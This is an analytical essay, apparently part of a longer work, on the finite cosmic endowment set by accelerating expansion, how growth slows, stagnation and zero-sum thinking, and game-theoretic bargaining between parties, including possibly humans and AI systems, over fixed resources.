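# Fixed cosmic resources and the shift from growth to dividing shares

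## What is fixed, and when growth has to end

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. On the standard model of cosmology, it is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. Most of the galaxies visible through telescopes are already too far away for anything leaving Earth today to reach. A civilization that keeps spreading will therefore eventually reach saturation, when everything within reach has been claimed and one party can gain resources only from another.

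Its growth will have slowed long before that. When people bargain, growth lets them settle disputes with new wealth instead of taking existing wealth from someone, so the end of growth raises the question of what they will do instead. Humans and AI systems may be among those who face this question, if they come to divide the endowment between them. Economics, history and game theory bear on the answer, as does the physics of how many resources there are, how fast anyone can reach them, and when growth becomes too slow to notice.

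### Fixed resources are not the same as opposed interests

Game theorists call a situation constant-sum when the parties are dividing a fixed total. If that total is value, as each party measures it, constant-sum is equivalent to zero-sum, because shifting the zero point on one party's scale makes the payoffs add up to zero without changing anyone's preferences. Saturation makes resources constant-sum, but it may not make value constant-sum.

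Suppose two parties are dividing 100 galaxies. If both have linear returns, meaning that each values every further galaxy as much as the last, then moving a galaxy from one to the other helps the recipient exactly as much as it hurts the other party. If both have diminishing returns, each values every further galaxy less than the last. For example, each might value its holding at the square root of its size. A guaranteed half is then worth about 7.1 to each party, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth only 5, so both gain from a settlement that rules out the gamble. Parties with linear returns would value both options at 50 and be indifferent between them. But if a war destroyed 20 of the 100 galaxies, an even chance of winning it would be worth only 40, so these parties should also prefer the peaceful half.

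Parties can also want different galaxies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that cares only for its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from far away, even under steeply diminishing returns, because it could use them to compute better plans for home and build stronger defenses around it. The physicist Olson (2022) answers in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that the returns drop to zero for any galaxy settled too late to send a signal back. If expansion runs close to the speed of light, seven-eighths of the final volume would be settled too late. A second party that valued happy lives wherever they were would want the whole volume, but the two would have much less to quarrel over than the total volume suggests.

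Most parties may still want a large share. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, because producing happiness, knowledge or almost anything else takes matter and energy. They add that value might even rise faster than the resources used to produce it. That would make a peaceful split less likely than linear returns would, because a party with such returns prefers the gamble to a guaranteed half.

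### Why accelerating expansion sets a limit

Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the scale of space at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. The gravity of matter slows the expansion, but matter thins out as space grows. "Dark energy" is the name for whatever speeds the expansion up (Davis 2026, *The Expanding Universe*). The leading candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy whose density stays the same as space expands. If dark energy is of this kind, it will increasingly dominate, and the expansion will approach an exponential. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the eventual doubling time at 12 billion years. Gravity still holds galaxies and galaxy clusters together, so the expansion happens between them.

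Because distances keep changing, it helps to measure on a map that does not. Comoving distance is actual distance divided by the scale factor, so that a galaxy carried along by the expansion keeps the same comoving distance forever, equal to its actual distance today. The comoving distance that a traveler covers is

R = ∫ v / a(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

where t₁ is the time of departure, t₂ the time of arrival, and v the speed relative to the galaxies the traveler is passing at that moment. In a short time dt the traveler crosses v dt of actual space. Dividing by a(t) converts that stretch into distance on today's map. Setting t₂ to infinity gives the greatest distance reachable at speed v.

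Even a traveler who never stops can cover only a limited distance on the map if expansion is exponential. The scale factor doubles every 12 billion years, so a traveler moving at constant speed covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total never exceeds twice the distance covered in the first period, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If the scale factor grew only in proportion to time, the distance covered in each period would shrink too slowly for the total to have a limit, and the traveler could eventually reach any point.

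A signal leaving today at the speed of light can reach a distance of at most 16.6 billion light-years by Olson's estimate and 16.5 billion by Ord's. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, gives 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light-years, based on older measurements of the expansion. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it holds 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those we can currently observe. The distance a craft can reach at a constant speed is proportional to that speed, so at half the speed of light the limit is a little over 8 billion light-years.

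However, a coasting spacecraft loses momentum as the universe expands. Ord notes that to maintain a constant speed, a craft must either thrust continuously or stop and relaunch along the way. Otherwise it can lose as much as half of its range.

### How much matter lies within reach

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the mass available to a civilization that stays within one supercluster (a very large group of galaxies) and to civilizations that travel at 50, 80 and 99 percent of light speed.

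| Reach | Distance (billion light-years) | Total mass (kg) | Dark matter (kg) | Stars (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 0.33 | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 2.3 × 10⁵² | 1.9 × 10⁵² | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |

The distances are shorter than Olson's rule predicts (8.3 billion light-years at half of light speed), probably because these craft coast. Relaunching along the way would roughly double their range and so multiply the mass they can reach by about eight, since volume grows as the cube of distance. Higher speed also extends the range, so going from 50 to 99 percent of light speed brings 36 times as much mass within reach.

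About 85 percent of the total in every row is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. Another 14 percent is gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be unusable too. Stars make up less than 1 percent, and planets and other solid bodies about a thousandth of 1 percent. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter could not hold information but might still serve as fuel if it can annihilate. The usable endowment is therefore uncertain by at least two orders of magnitude at any given speed. It might not even be fixed, because dark energy keeps its density as space grows, so its total rises without bound. Ord observes that anyone who could extract it would have a supply that dwarfed everything else, but Sandberg and colleagues judge it unusable in principle.

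The endowment also shrinks while nobody collects it. Ord estimates the loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. At that rate, a delay of 50 million years would shrink the endowment by 1 percent. A civilization with no rivals therefore has almost no reason to hurry, and could better use the time to make its spacecraft faster or its departure safer.

It is hard to see why any creature with diminishing returns to resources would fight over quantities this large. Ord's lowest figure for the affectable universe is 10²¹ stars. Shared equally among ten billion people, that is 100 billion stars each, about as many as a large galaxy contains.

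### Whether dark energy is weakening

The limit depends on dark energy staying constant, and recent sky surveys give some reason to doubt that it does. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w, is always −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey of millions of galaxies, found a 3.1-sigma preference for a changing w when it combined distance measurements from its second data release with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma departure about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want five sigma to claim a discovery. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that adding supernovae (exploding stars) as distance markers gave 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalog.

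A recalibration of the supernova data has since lowered the highest of those figures from 4.2 sigma to 3.2, as *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) recounts. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses new microwave data from the South Pole Telescope, reports a preference of 2.5 to 3.3 sigma, again depending on the supernova data. The largest supernova sample so far, with 2,884 supernovae, yields 3.3 sigma in *Supernovae Unite* (2026), though a Bayesian comparison of the same models gives only weak support to a changing w. The whole signal may also have another cause. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) supposes that more of the microwave background scattered on its way to us than the usual analysis allows. On that assumption, the microwave and DESI data contain no evidence for a changing w, and adding supernovae brings the preference to less than 2 sigma.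 A 3 sigma preference from several overlapping datasets is enough to justify further study, but well short of enough to discard the standard model.

In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested that the universe's expansion was not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects this.

If the hint is right, the endowment is probably larger. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated that a rocket's reach grows as w rises above −1 and becomes infinite once w is −1/3 or more. *Supernovae Unite* fits the data with w at −0.86 today and rising steadily as space expands. If that rise continued, w would pass −1/3 when distances had grown by about 90 percent, roughly 11 billion years from now. Acceleration would then end and the limit would vanish. But the rise is a straight line fitted to the past, and nobody has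 grounds to trust it that far ahead. A rocket's reach depends on how space expands over all future time, so measurements of the past, however precise, cannot settle the limit alone.

Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a less favorable but remote possibility, a Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and the universe collapses. If w instead fell and stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord thinks even unlimited reach may not bring unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed by the time anyone arrives, and over a large enough region a civilization would run into others like itself, which would block its expansion on every side.

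### When growth has to slow

The exact size of the endowment hardly affects when growth has to end. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure, or 3.8 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Under the very generous assumption that a civilization can convert all the mass in the bottom row of the table above into energy, dark matter included, E = mc² gives a supply of 2 × 10⁶⁹ joules. If use grows by 2 percent a year, cumulative use would reach that limit in about 5,500 years.

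Changing the assumptions moves the date by only a few hundred to a few thousand years. A single supercluster, with a 70,000th of the mass, would last about 4,900 years. The light of all the stars within reach at 99 percent of light speed would last about as long, if nothing else were converted to energy. Halving the growth rate to 1 percent roughly doubles the time, to 10,800 years. Greater efficiency also adds only a limited amount of time. At 2 percent growth, annual use rises by a factor of 10⁴⁷ over 5,500 years, so a civilization would have to become 10⁴⁷ times more efficient to continue for another 5,500 years with the same matter. Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting to compute in a much colder universe could yield up to 10³⁰ times more computation per joule, but at 2 percent growth even that would add only about 3,500 years.

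No civilization could follow this path, because in 5,500 years nothing from Earth can travel farther than 5,500 light-years, which is not far enough to leave the Milky Way. The speed of light stops exponential growth well before the supply does. After that, a civilization can grow only by expanding outward, which is much slower. If its frontier advances at a steady speed v, after time t it fills a sphere of radius vt, whose volume is proportional to t³. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t. This rate does not depend on v, so faster ships make the sphere bigger at every date but do not change the percentage by which it grows. The rate is 2 percent a year after 150 years of expansion, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years, and 0.0003 percent after a million years.

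The cube law assumes evenly spread matter, which Ord says is a fair description only above about 300 million light-years. At smaller scales, growth would be less even. While a civilization's frontier crosses the flat disc of the Milky Way, its territory grows more like t², at a rate of about 2/t. Reaching the next large galaxy might double its holdings, but only after a journey of millions of years. These complications do not change the conclusion. Nor does a weakening of dark energy, because the 3/t rate comes from geometry and would hold even in a universe with no limit.

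Material growth becomes negligible within a few thousand years, but a civilization could keep reaching new galaxies for tens of billions of years after that. By Ord's figures, a civilization traveling at a constant fraction of light speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies it can ever reach, and 100 billion to reach 99 percent of them.

### What growth does for a bargain

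Suppose a party holds a share s of some total, and a new agreement cuts its share to s'. Meanwhile the total has grown by a fraction g. The party now holds s'(1 + g) of what the total used to be, so it is better off than before whenever

s'(1 + g) > s.

A party whose share falls from 50 percent to 45 needs the total to grow by just over 11 percent to have as much as it did before. At 2 percent growth a year, this takes between five and six years, well within a human career, so a negotiator can honestly promise the party that its loss will be temporary. Under outward expansion, the wait is always about 3.6 percent of the time since expansion began, so the later the loss occurs, the longer it takes to recover.

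| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Wait until 45% exceeds the old 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 36 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,600 years |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 36,000 years |

The inequality matters only to a party that compares its holding with what it had before. A party may instead compare its holding with what it would have had by standing firm, s(1 + g), and then it loses whenever its share falls, however large g is. Or it may care about rank, such as having a bigger fleet than its neighbor's, and growth that enlarges both fleets doesn't give it that.

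How far ahead each party looks also matters. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a party values the next period relative to this one. With an annual factor of 0.99, compensation that arrives in 36 years keeps about 70 percent of its value, while compensation that arrives in 36,000 years is worth almost nothing. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization running as software could pause or slow its own thinking, which would make the wait for a distant reward feel shorter. Growth of 0.0003 percent a year may be enough for such a civilization. Humans and AI systems could therefore disagree about whether the same slow growth in the total matters.

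### Two rival expectations

One might expect bargaining to become calmer at saturation, when every galaxy has an owner. Until then, a party with rivals has a reason to hurry that Ord's lone civilization lacks, because rivals will take whatever it leaves. Nobody can be sure how large the others will become, so a settlement made today may look foolish once they have expanded further. At saturation the race is over, holdings are known, and no windfall can upset the balance. If returns diminish, everyone will by then be rich enough to have little use for a neighbor's share. The expansion of the universe will also eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another, after which, as Ord notes, a disaster in one group can no longer spread to the rest.

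Saturation might instead make bargaining more hostile. With g at zero, the inequality fails for every cut, so each concession is a permanent loss. Nobody can compensate a discontented party out of next year's surplus. Stagnation may also encourage zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains tend to be another's losses, among parties who could still benefit from bargaining. If returns are linear, that belief is correct about the division itself, and only the losses from fighting would deter anyone from it.

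Much of the disagreement depends on whether civilizations can defend what they own. Sandberg and colleagues have to assume they can, and concede that their hypothesis about dormant civilizations fails if colonized regions cannot be reliably protected. If defense is easy, nobody gains from a war over a fixed total, and the losers' resentment may not matter much. But the end of expansion gives civilizations a reason to fight if attack is easy, because the only galaxies left worth taking belong to others.

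The two expectations also rest on different events. Calm is supposed to come from the closing of the frontier and strife from the end of growth, and by the estimates above, these are billions of years apart. In between, an impatient party would see the total as fixed for practical purposes, since the frontier adds almost nothing to it each year. A patient party with linear returns would still see nearly everything left to race for, because a million years into an expansion at close to light speed, civilization would hold less than a trillionth of the volume it could eventually fill.

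## How stagnation encourages zero-sum thinking

People who see almost no growth in their lifetimes may treat the total as fixed while it is still growing. Several social scientists have proposed that when an economy grows slowly and few families move up, people rarely see anyone gain without someone else losing. In their account, people then conclude that one person's gain usually comes at another's expense, and they demand that governments protect or enlarge their share. If this is right, a civilization growing by 0.0003 percent a year could quarrel as if it had reached saturation, billions of years before it had.

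### Limited good

In *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), the anthropologist George Foster drew on fieldwork in Tzintzuntzan, a village in western Mexico. He argued that peasants there behaved as if everything worth having, including land, money, health, love and honor, existed in a fixed amount that they could not increase. On this view, a family in a closed village could get ahead only at the expense of others. Since nobody could be sure who was losing, any family's rise looked like a threat to all the rest.

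No villager stated this belief, so Foster inferred it from what they did. Families hid any improvement in their circumstances. Those who visibly prospered faced gossip, threats of witchcraft and sometimes violence, or were pressured to spend their surplus on a costly fiesta.

Foster thought the peasants were "usually very near the truth" about their economy. Land was scarce, farming methods had barely changed in centuries, and extra work produced little extra wealth. The villagers made an exception for money from outside, such as wages from seasonal work in the United States. They envied the people who earned it but did not punish them, because the money had taken nothing from their neighbors. Yet they applied zero-sum logic even to things that were not scarce. Potters refused to admit learning a new technique from a neighbor, as if copying it had taken something from him.

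In *The Zero-Sum Society* (1980), the economist Lester Thurow applied the idea to American politics after a decade of inflation, oil shocks and slow growth. He argued that these problems had solutions, but that every solution would make some group substantially poorer, and each group had enough political power to block the ones that hurt it.

Benjamin Friedman, another economist, argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth also makes people more tolerant. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against the people around them. In a growing economy everyone can do better than before, but nobody can rise in rank unless someone else falls. Friedman thought that people whose lives are improving care less about rank, and so become more open to immigrants and minorities and more willing to help the poor. On this view, the benefit depends on rising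 living standards, so even a very rich society would lose it if growth stopped. The same would be true at saturation, however many stars each person owned. Friedman conceded one large exception, the Great Depression, when Americans responded to economic disaster with the New Deal.

### A survey of 20,400 Americans

To test the chain, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023 for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale: that when one ethnic group becomes richer, it is generally at the expense of other groups; that noncitizens gain at the expense of citizens; that when one country gains from trade, another loses; and that one income class gains at the expense of others.

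People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the answers into a single index from 0 to 1, weighting them to capture as much of the shared variation as possible. The average score was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

They also asked where respondents' parents and grandparents lived, what work they did, and how their household incomes compared with other families'. Because a grandparent's childhood household was also a great-grandparent's household, the answers cover four generations. The table shows the difference in the index associated with each experience, adjusted for age, gender, education, party, state and (where it varies) race.

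| Experience | Difference in index | Share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent one income step above parents | −0.022 | 10% |
| Parents one step above grandparents | −0.024 | 11% |
| Grandparents one step above great-grandparents | −0.019 | 8% |
| Respondent immigrated | −0.041 | 19% |
| A parent immigrated | −0.029 | 13% |
| A grandparent immigrated | about 0 | about 0% |
| Enslaved ancestor, all respondents | +0.084 | 40% |
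| Enslaved ancestor, Black respondents | +0.020 | 10% |
| Enslaved ancestor, White respondents | +0.144 | 68% |

A step is one point on a five-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average." One step makes little difference, but a family that rose a step in each of three generations would score about 0.065 lower, close to a third of a standard deviation. People may misremember how well their families did, and a zero-sum outlook might bias their memories, but Chinoy and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured mobility by occupation.

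The pattern comes mainly from upward moves. People whose families had slipped did not score noticeably higher than people whose families had stayed put, which fits poorly with a theory that economic disappointment encourages zero-sum thinking. The mobility measure is also weaker evidence about growth than it seems. Respondents compared their families with other families of the same period, so they were reporting rank. One family can rise in rank only if another falls, and this can happen often even in a society with no growth. If rising does make people less zero-sum and falling has little effect, movement between ranks would reduce zero-sum thinking on average even at saturation.

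Chinoy and colleagues suggest that immigrants score low on zero-sum thinking because they improved their lives without making anyone else worse off. People who already think in less zero-sum terms may also be more willing to emigrate. Growing up among immigrants seems to matter much less. Respondents scored lower if their grandparents came from counties that had many immigrants between 1860 and 1920, but a 12-point difference in the immigrant share went with a difference of only 0.005 in the index.

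The enslavement results are the largest and the hardest to trust. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as enslavement, and 44 percent of Black respondents did not know whether they had an enslaved ancestor. Chinoy and colleagues counted these people as having none. In later waves, respondents could choose from a list of episodes, and 4.8 percent reported an ancestor among the Japanese Americans whom the US government interned during World War II, although people of Japanese descent make up only about half a percent of the US population. Some respondents probably said yes to every question, which would also raise their scores on the zero-sum index because agreement always counts as zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues report that their main results survive when they reword the statements or keep only the most attentive respondents. Even so, the figure for White respondents looks too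 large to accept as reported.

Chinoy and colleagues argue that slavery led to racism that harmed all Black Americans, whether or not their own ancestors were slaves, which plausibly explains why the difference among Black respondents is small. Black Americans scored about 0.05 higher than White Americans overall. Respondents of all races also scored slightly higher if they grew up in counties where slaves made up a larger share of the population in 1860.

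### From belief to political demands

Zero-sum thinkers wanted more redistribution from rich to poor, more affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and tighter limits on immigration. Chinoy and colleagues also scored these views from 0 to 1. From the lowest possible zero-sum score to the highest, support for redistribution rose by 0.13 among households earning less than $25,000 and by 0.20 among those earning more than $100,000. Part of this increase reflects overlap between the two measures, since anyone who thinks the rich gain at others' expense already has an argument for taxing them. With the question about income classes left out of the zero-sum score, the increases were 0.04 and 0.12. Among people with no recent immigrant ancestors, opposition to immigration rose by 0.17, or by 0.07 without the question about noncitizens.

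Self-interest explains little of the link between zero-sum belief and support for redistribution or gender equality. The link with redistribution was stronger among the rich, who would pay for it, and the link with gender equality was stronger among men than among women. Someone who believes that one group gained its wealth at another's expense has a reason to want it returned, even if he belongs to the group that would pay. Zero-sum belief can therefore produce demands for fair shares, which a bargain could meet. But it also turns people against newcomers, whom they see as extra claimants on a fixed total.

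Democrats scored somewhat higher on zero-sum thinking than Republicans on average, but most of the variation was within the parties. The most zero-sum Democrats were more hostile to immigration than other Democrats and more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The most zero-sum Republicans were more supportive of redistribution than other Republicans.

Political views may shape zero-sum beliefs as well as result from them. Democrats gave more zero-sum answers about ethnicity, trade and income, and Republicans about citizenship, so people may use zero-sum reasoning when it supports what they already want. Chinoy and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2011 study by the psychologists Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers, in which White respondents seemed to think that less bias against Black people meant more bias against White people. The overall index reduces this problem by averaging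 over several topics, but it cannot show whether the political views or the zero-sum beliefs came first.

### Growth in childhood

Younger Americans tend to think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, and they grew up with slower economic growth. Before 1970, incomes in the poorer half of the US population rose by 12 to 88 percent per decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from −5 to 14 percent. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of slow growth from the effect of being young, because nearly all young Americans grew up with slow growth.

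Chinoy and colleagues therefore turned to the World Values Survey, which asked roughly 192,000 people in 72 countries whether people can only get rich at others' expense or whether wealth can grow enough for everyone. Countries boomed and stagnated at different times, so people of the same age had grown up in different conditions. Those who had seen faster growth in their first 20 years saw wealth as less zero-sum. In an interview with EIG, *The Roots of Our Zero-Sum Moment* (2026), co-author Stefanie Stantcheva says that the age pattern reverses in emerging economies, where the young have often seen more growth than their elders.

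Nobody chooses the growth rate of their childhood, so this is better evidence of cause than a family's own account of its rise. But the effect is tiny. Each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with a zero-sum score 0.0037 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. By that estimate, a fall from 2 percent growth to none would raise the average score by about 0.007, or roughly 2 percent of a standard deviation. Permanent stagnation might have a larger effect than 20 slow years, because the people in these surveys could still expect growth to return. No survey can test this, since nobody has grown up in a modern economy that everyone knew would never grow again.

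Cities do not fit well with the idea that stagnation encourages zero-sum thinking. Stantcheva reports that city dwellers are significantly more zero-sum than rural Americans, although US cities tend to be richer and offer more opportunities. She does not know whether cities make people zero-sum or attract people who already are. Her interviewer, Cardiff Garcia, suggests that competing for housing and good schools in places like New York may affect how people see everything else. If so, everyday competition may matter more than the growth rate. A fast-growing economy could then still produce zero-sum thinkers, and a stagnant one might produce fewer if people had less to compete for.

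### Why contests favor beliefs that discourage effort

Foster noticed that villagers who saw the world as zero-sum also put little faith in hard work. Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, built a model to explain why such attitudes survive. People meet in pairs, and each chooses an effort x, which costs x/2 and yields A√x, where A stands for the level of technology. A fraction α of what each person gains comes from the partner, so person i's payoff is

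U = A(√xᵢ − α√xⱼ) − xᵢ/2

When α is 0, nobody's gain hurts anyone, but when α is 1, each person's gain comes entirely at the other's expense, as when two shopkeepers compete for a fixed set of customers.

Some people hold demotivating beliefs, such as that success attracts witchcraft or that only luck matters. Someone who holds such a belief with strength θ acts as if the return to effort were only 1 − θ times its true value, and therefore chooses x = (1 − θ)²A².

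Suppose A is 1 and the contest is pure. If both people see the returns correctly, each chooses an effort of 1. Their gains cancel out, and the effort leaves each with −0.5. If both discount the returns by half, effort falls to 0.25 and each loses 0.125. But someone who discounts the returns while the partner does not ends up with −0.625, which is worse than competing at full strength. The false belief therefore helps a person only if the partner is likely to share it.

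Bergeron and colleagues therefore assume that, with probability σ, a person meets someone who shares their belief, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Beliefs spread when their holders do better materially. Over time, the whole population comes to hold the belief with strength θ = σα, provided somebody held it at the start. In a pure contest with σ at 0.25, everyone ends up discounting the returns to effort by a quarter, and effort falls by 44 percent. If one person's gain doesn't hurt others, the accurate belief spreads instead.

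The belief that spreads in this model is a false one about effort. The players know from the start how zero-sum their situation is, and this knowledge doesn't affect how hard they compete. An earlier version of the paper by Bergeron and colleagues added that demotivating beliefs reduce long-run growth, which would make stagnation lead to more stagnation. At saturation there would be no growth left to lose, so reducing wasted effort would be a pure gain.

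To test the model, Bergeron and colleagues surveyed about 200 people in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019 in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In both years, people who saw gains as zero-sum were more envious of others' success. They also had stronger witchcraft beliefs in 2015, but this link had almost disappeared by 2019. Between the surveys, a violent conflict brought a surge of foreign aid, and the average zero-sum score fell from 0.37 to 0.16. Bergeron and colleagues compare the aid to the outside wealth that Foster's villagers tolerated. If they are right, beliefs can change within a few years when new resources arrive, but a war and its aftermath also change many other things that could explain the drop.

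They also ran an experiment with 124 of the participants, in groups of about eight. In one version, the best scorer on a French test won 15,000 Congolese francs, the second-best 5,000 and everyone else 500. In the other, each person drew a marble from a basket for one of the same prizes and then put it back, so one person's win did not reduce anyone else's chances. Participants could then pay 100 francs to cut another player's payoff by 500. They did this to winners 44 percent of the time after the test and 22 percent after the draw.

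This is the clearest causal evidence in the chain, though it concerns spite in a single session and is not direct evidence about growth or lasting beliefs. The two versions differed not only in whether the prizes were zero-sum but also in whether people won them by skill in a test or luck in a draw, and people may resent losing a test more.

### Being right about a fixed total

Stantcheva argues that zero-sum thinking is not just a bias, because many people have lived through situations where others really did gain at their expense. In the AEA's research summary *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), her coauthor Sahil Chinoy likewise warns against dismissing it as irrational. But people also see situations as zero-sum when they aren't. The psychologist Daniel Meegan showed this in 2010 with students at a university that graded work against a fixed standard,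 so any number of them could get top marks. After seeing that many classmates had received high grades, the students predicted a lower grade for the next student, as if only a limited number of high grades were available.

A party that calculates total resources, as an AI system might, would avoid some of these mistakes. A million years into an expansion, humans might see no growth in their lifetimes and conclude that the total was fixed. A party that had done the calculation would know that the total was still on course to double in about 260,000 years.

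At saturation, the belief that matter is fixed would be correct. But it would be a mistake to treat everything else as fixed too, as Foster's potters did. Civilizations could still gain by copying one another's designs, trading galaxies and avoiding war.

Accurate beliefs would not make the parties compete less, however. In the model of Bergeron and colleagues, two people who understand a pure contest perfectly each lose 0.5 through their effort and gain nothing in return. Both would do better if they agreed to exert less effort, so that each lost only 0.125. But either could then break the agreement by returning to full effort and finish with 0. In the model, shared false beliefs can lead both sides to compete less. Parties without such beliefs would need an enforceable agreement to do the same.

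## How growth changes the incentive to cooperate or to grab

War destroys part of what the parties are dividing, as with the 100 galaxies earlier, so a fixed total doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that this loss leaves a range of splits that both sides prefer to war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

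More generally, suppose that party A would win a war with probability p, and that the war would cost the two parties c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. If both have linear returns, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the combined cost of fighting, and diminishing returns make it wider. The range exists whether or not the total is growing, as long as the parties can divide what they are fighting over and don't enjoy gambling with it.

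Bargaining can still fail if the parties hide their strength from each other. If both states in Fearon's example felt certain of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one party would later have reason to break the deal. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks both failures are especially likely between humans and AI systems, whose capabilities are hard to measure and may rise suddenly. Growth mainly affects the commitment problem. When nobody can enforce an agreement, the parties will keep it only if keeping it is worth more to them than breaking it.

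### When the future is worth more than the grab

Game theorists study unenforced promises with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, and if both defect, each receives a smaller payoff, P. If only one defects, it receives T, the highest payoff, and the other receives S, the lowest. In a single round, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

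Now suppose that they play forever, that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round, and that all payoffs grow by a fraction g per round. With a discount factor of b, cooperating is worth R + b(1 + g)R + b²(1 + g)²R + …, while defecting brings T once and P, growing at the same rate, ever after. As long as b(1 + g) is below 1, these sums are finite, and cooperating is at least as good if

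b(1 + g) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is a party's immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is how much less it gets afterward. If T is 10, R is 2 and P is 1, the threshold is 8/9, or 0.889. The table shows the value of each choice to a party with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Growth per round | b(1 + g) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.918 | 24.4 | 21.2 |
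| 0 | 0.900 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| −2% | 0.882 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

In this example, cooperation survives the end of growth but not a 2 percent decline. Growth has the same effect as patience because both make the future count for more. A 2 percent difference in either is small, so with these payoffs, a fall from 2 percent growth to none would change the behavior only of parties with discount factors between 0.871 and 0.889. More patient parties would cooperate in both cases, and less patient ones in neither.

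Parties inside that narrow band may not cooperate even while growth lasts. If they know when growth will end, they know that both will defect from then on. In the last round before that date, neither can lose anything by defecting, so both do. By the same reasoning, they defect in every earlier round too, at least if S is so low (−10, say) that they cannot profit by taking turns as the victim. Uncertainty about the date could preserve cooperation for a while.

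Economists have applied the same logic to firms that keep their prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) considers two firms that can share the profit equally, or one can undercut the other and take all of it until a price war begins. The firms cooperate if b(1 + g) is at least ½, where b is the weight they give to next period's profit relative to this period's and g is the market's growth rate. Cooperation is hardest at the start of a recession, when there is still a lot to grab but future profits are falling. A civilization that reached saturation with a large stock of energy it could only use up would be in a similar position.

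Ivaldi and colleagues assume that the number of firms stays the same, but growing markets attract newcomers. With n equal firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a third firm raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, and the market would have to grow 33 percent per period to offset that. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, found that the prospect of entry can destroy cooperation before the newcomer arrives, even if all the firms could cooperate afterward. Whether cooperation is easier before or after entry depends on how the firms punish cheating. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) finds that it is easier before entry when firms use the most effective punishments.

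An expanding civilization could face this problem whenever a distant colony broke away and made its own claims. At saturation, no unclaimed territory would be left for newcomers to start on, so new claimants could come only from the breakup of existing parties. If saturation kept the number of parties low, this might help cooperation more than losing a few percent of growth would hurt it.

### When a larger total is a bigger prize

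Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, reach a gloomier result, in which growth itself brings on the conflict. Two parties, A and B, own shares s and 1 − s of a total Q, which the two economists call the pie. In each period, each party either enlarges the pie by w or tries to raise its own share by k. Let a be 1 for a party that builds and 0 for one that grabs. The new pie and A's new share are then

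Q′ = Q + w(a_A + a_B)

s′ = s + k(a_B − a_A)

with s′ kept between 0 and 1. A receives s′Q′ in that period and B receives the rest. If both grab, their efforts cancel and nothing changes. A party can therefore always protect its share by grabbing, but it cannot build at the same time.

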